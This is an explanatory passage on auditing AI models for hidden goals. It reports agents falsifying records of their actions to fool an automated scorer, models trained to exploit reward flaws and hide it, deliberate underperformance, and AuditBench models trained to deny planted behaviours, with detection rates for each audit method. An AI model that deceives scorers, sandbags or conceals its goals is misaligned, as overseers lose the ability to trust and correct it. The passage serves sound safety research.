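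Written reasoning is more specific. It suggested the puzzle motive in the shutdown experiment, and it let METR see that the agents that discussed falsifying their transcripts were trying to deceive an automated scorer, not people. Reasoning is most believable when the model doesn't expect it to be judged, because otherwise the model would have a motive to tidy it up. The Hugging Face agents tried to falsify the records of their actions but showed no interest in falsifying their reasoning, apparently because they didn't expect the scorer to look at it. Their reasoning is therefore more trustworthy than those records, about 7 per cent of which contained at least some falsified entries.

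Asking a model about its goals takes the least effort of any method. Researchers have tested it, along with inspecting a model's internals, on models in which they had planted secrets. In 2025, Marks and colleagues trained a language model to exploit flaws in how its training was scored, and not to admit that this was its objective. They then asked four teams who didn't know the objective to find it, and three succeeded. People can therefore sometimes uncover a concealed goal, but this evidence comes from one model, and the teams couldn't repeat the exercise once they knew the answer. In a similar exercise, also in 2025, Taylor and colleagues found that conversation alone wasn't enough to identify models that were deliberately underperforming.

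Bricken and colleagues made the exercise repeatable by replacing the human teams with AI agents. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) then extended it from one model to 56 in *AuditBench*. They gave each version of an open model, Llama 3.3 70B, one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or giving only positive feedback to researchers from the AI company Anthropic. Some versions learned their behaviour from example conversations and others from invented documents that described it. Each version was then trained not to confess, in one of two ways. An investigating agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour, and it succeeded if any guess was right.

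| What the investigator could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation | 35.5% |
| Conversation, plus a program that had the model continue many varied texts | 58.0% |
| Conversation, plus a program that had the model write many users' messages | 53.2% |
| Conversation, plus changes to the model's internal activity meant to make it more honest | 22.3% |

Direct questions worked poorly because the models had been deliberately trained not to confess. Before that training, they often admitted their behaviour when asked, and afterwards they did so much less often. When the models were altered to force honesty, they often confessed to faults they didn't have, which sent the investigator after false leads. A denial or a confession is therefore weak evidence on its own.

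Indirect methods did better. When a program made one model write the user's side of a conversation, the model wrote users who said they worked at Anthropic. This prompted the investigator to compare how the model treated people from different companies. The investigator found the favouritism in 14 or 15 of 16 runs this way, but rarely through ordinary conversation.

Reading the models' internals gave mixed results. Internal tools raised the average success rate from 40 to 47 per cent for models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had the milder training against confession. For one such model, which was biased against regulating AI, a tool that picks out concepts active inside the network raised the success rate from 1 run in 16 to 8 in 16. But internal tools made almost no difference for models that had learned from conversations and had the same milder training, and they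 slightly lowered the success rate where the training against confession was stronger. The average success rate was lowest, at 22 per cent, for models that had learned from conversations and had the stronger training.

An audit that finds nothing is therefore weak evidence that a model has no hidden behaviour. If audits never raise false alarms and detect 22 per cent of hidden behaviours, an audit that finds nothing lowers a prior probability of 0.10 only to 0.08. With the best tool, which detects 58 per cent, the probability falls to 0.045. Hidden behaviours might be harder to detect in real cases, since Sheshadri and colleagues planted each one with narrow training, which may leave clearer traces inside a model than a goal that developed gradually would.

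An observer can have good evidence and still infer the wrong motive. One model became more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. The investigator had summaries that described exactly this, but mistook it for flattery. An observer who accepted that explanation would predict that the model will agree with a user's mistakes, when it had only learned to become more enthusiastic.
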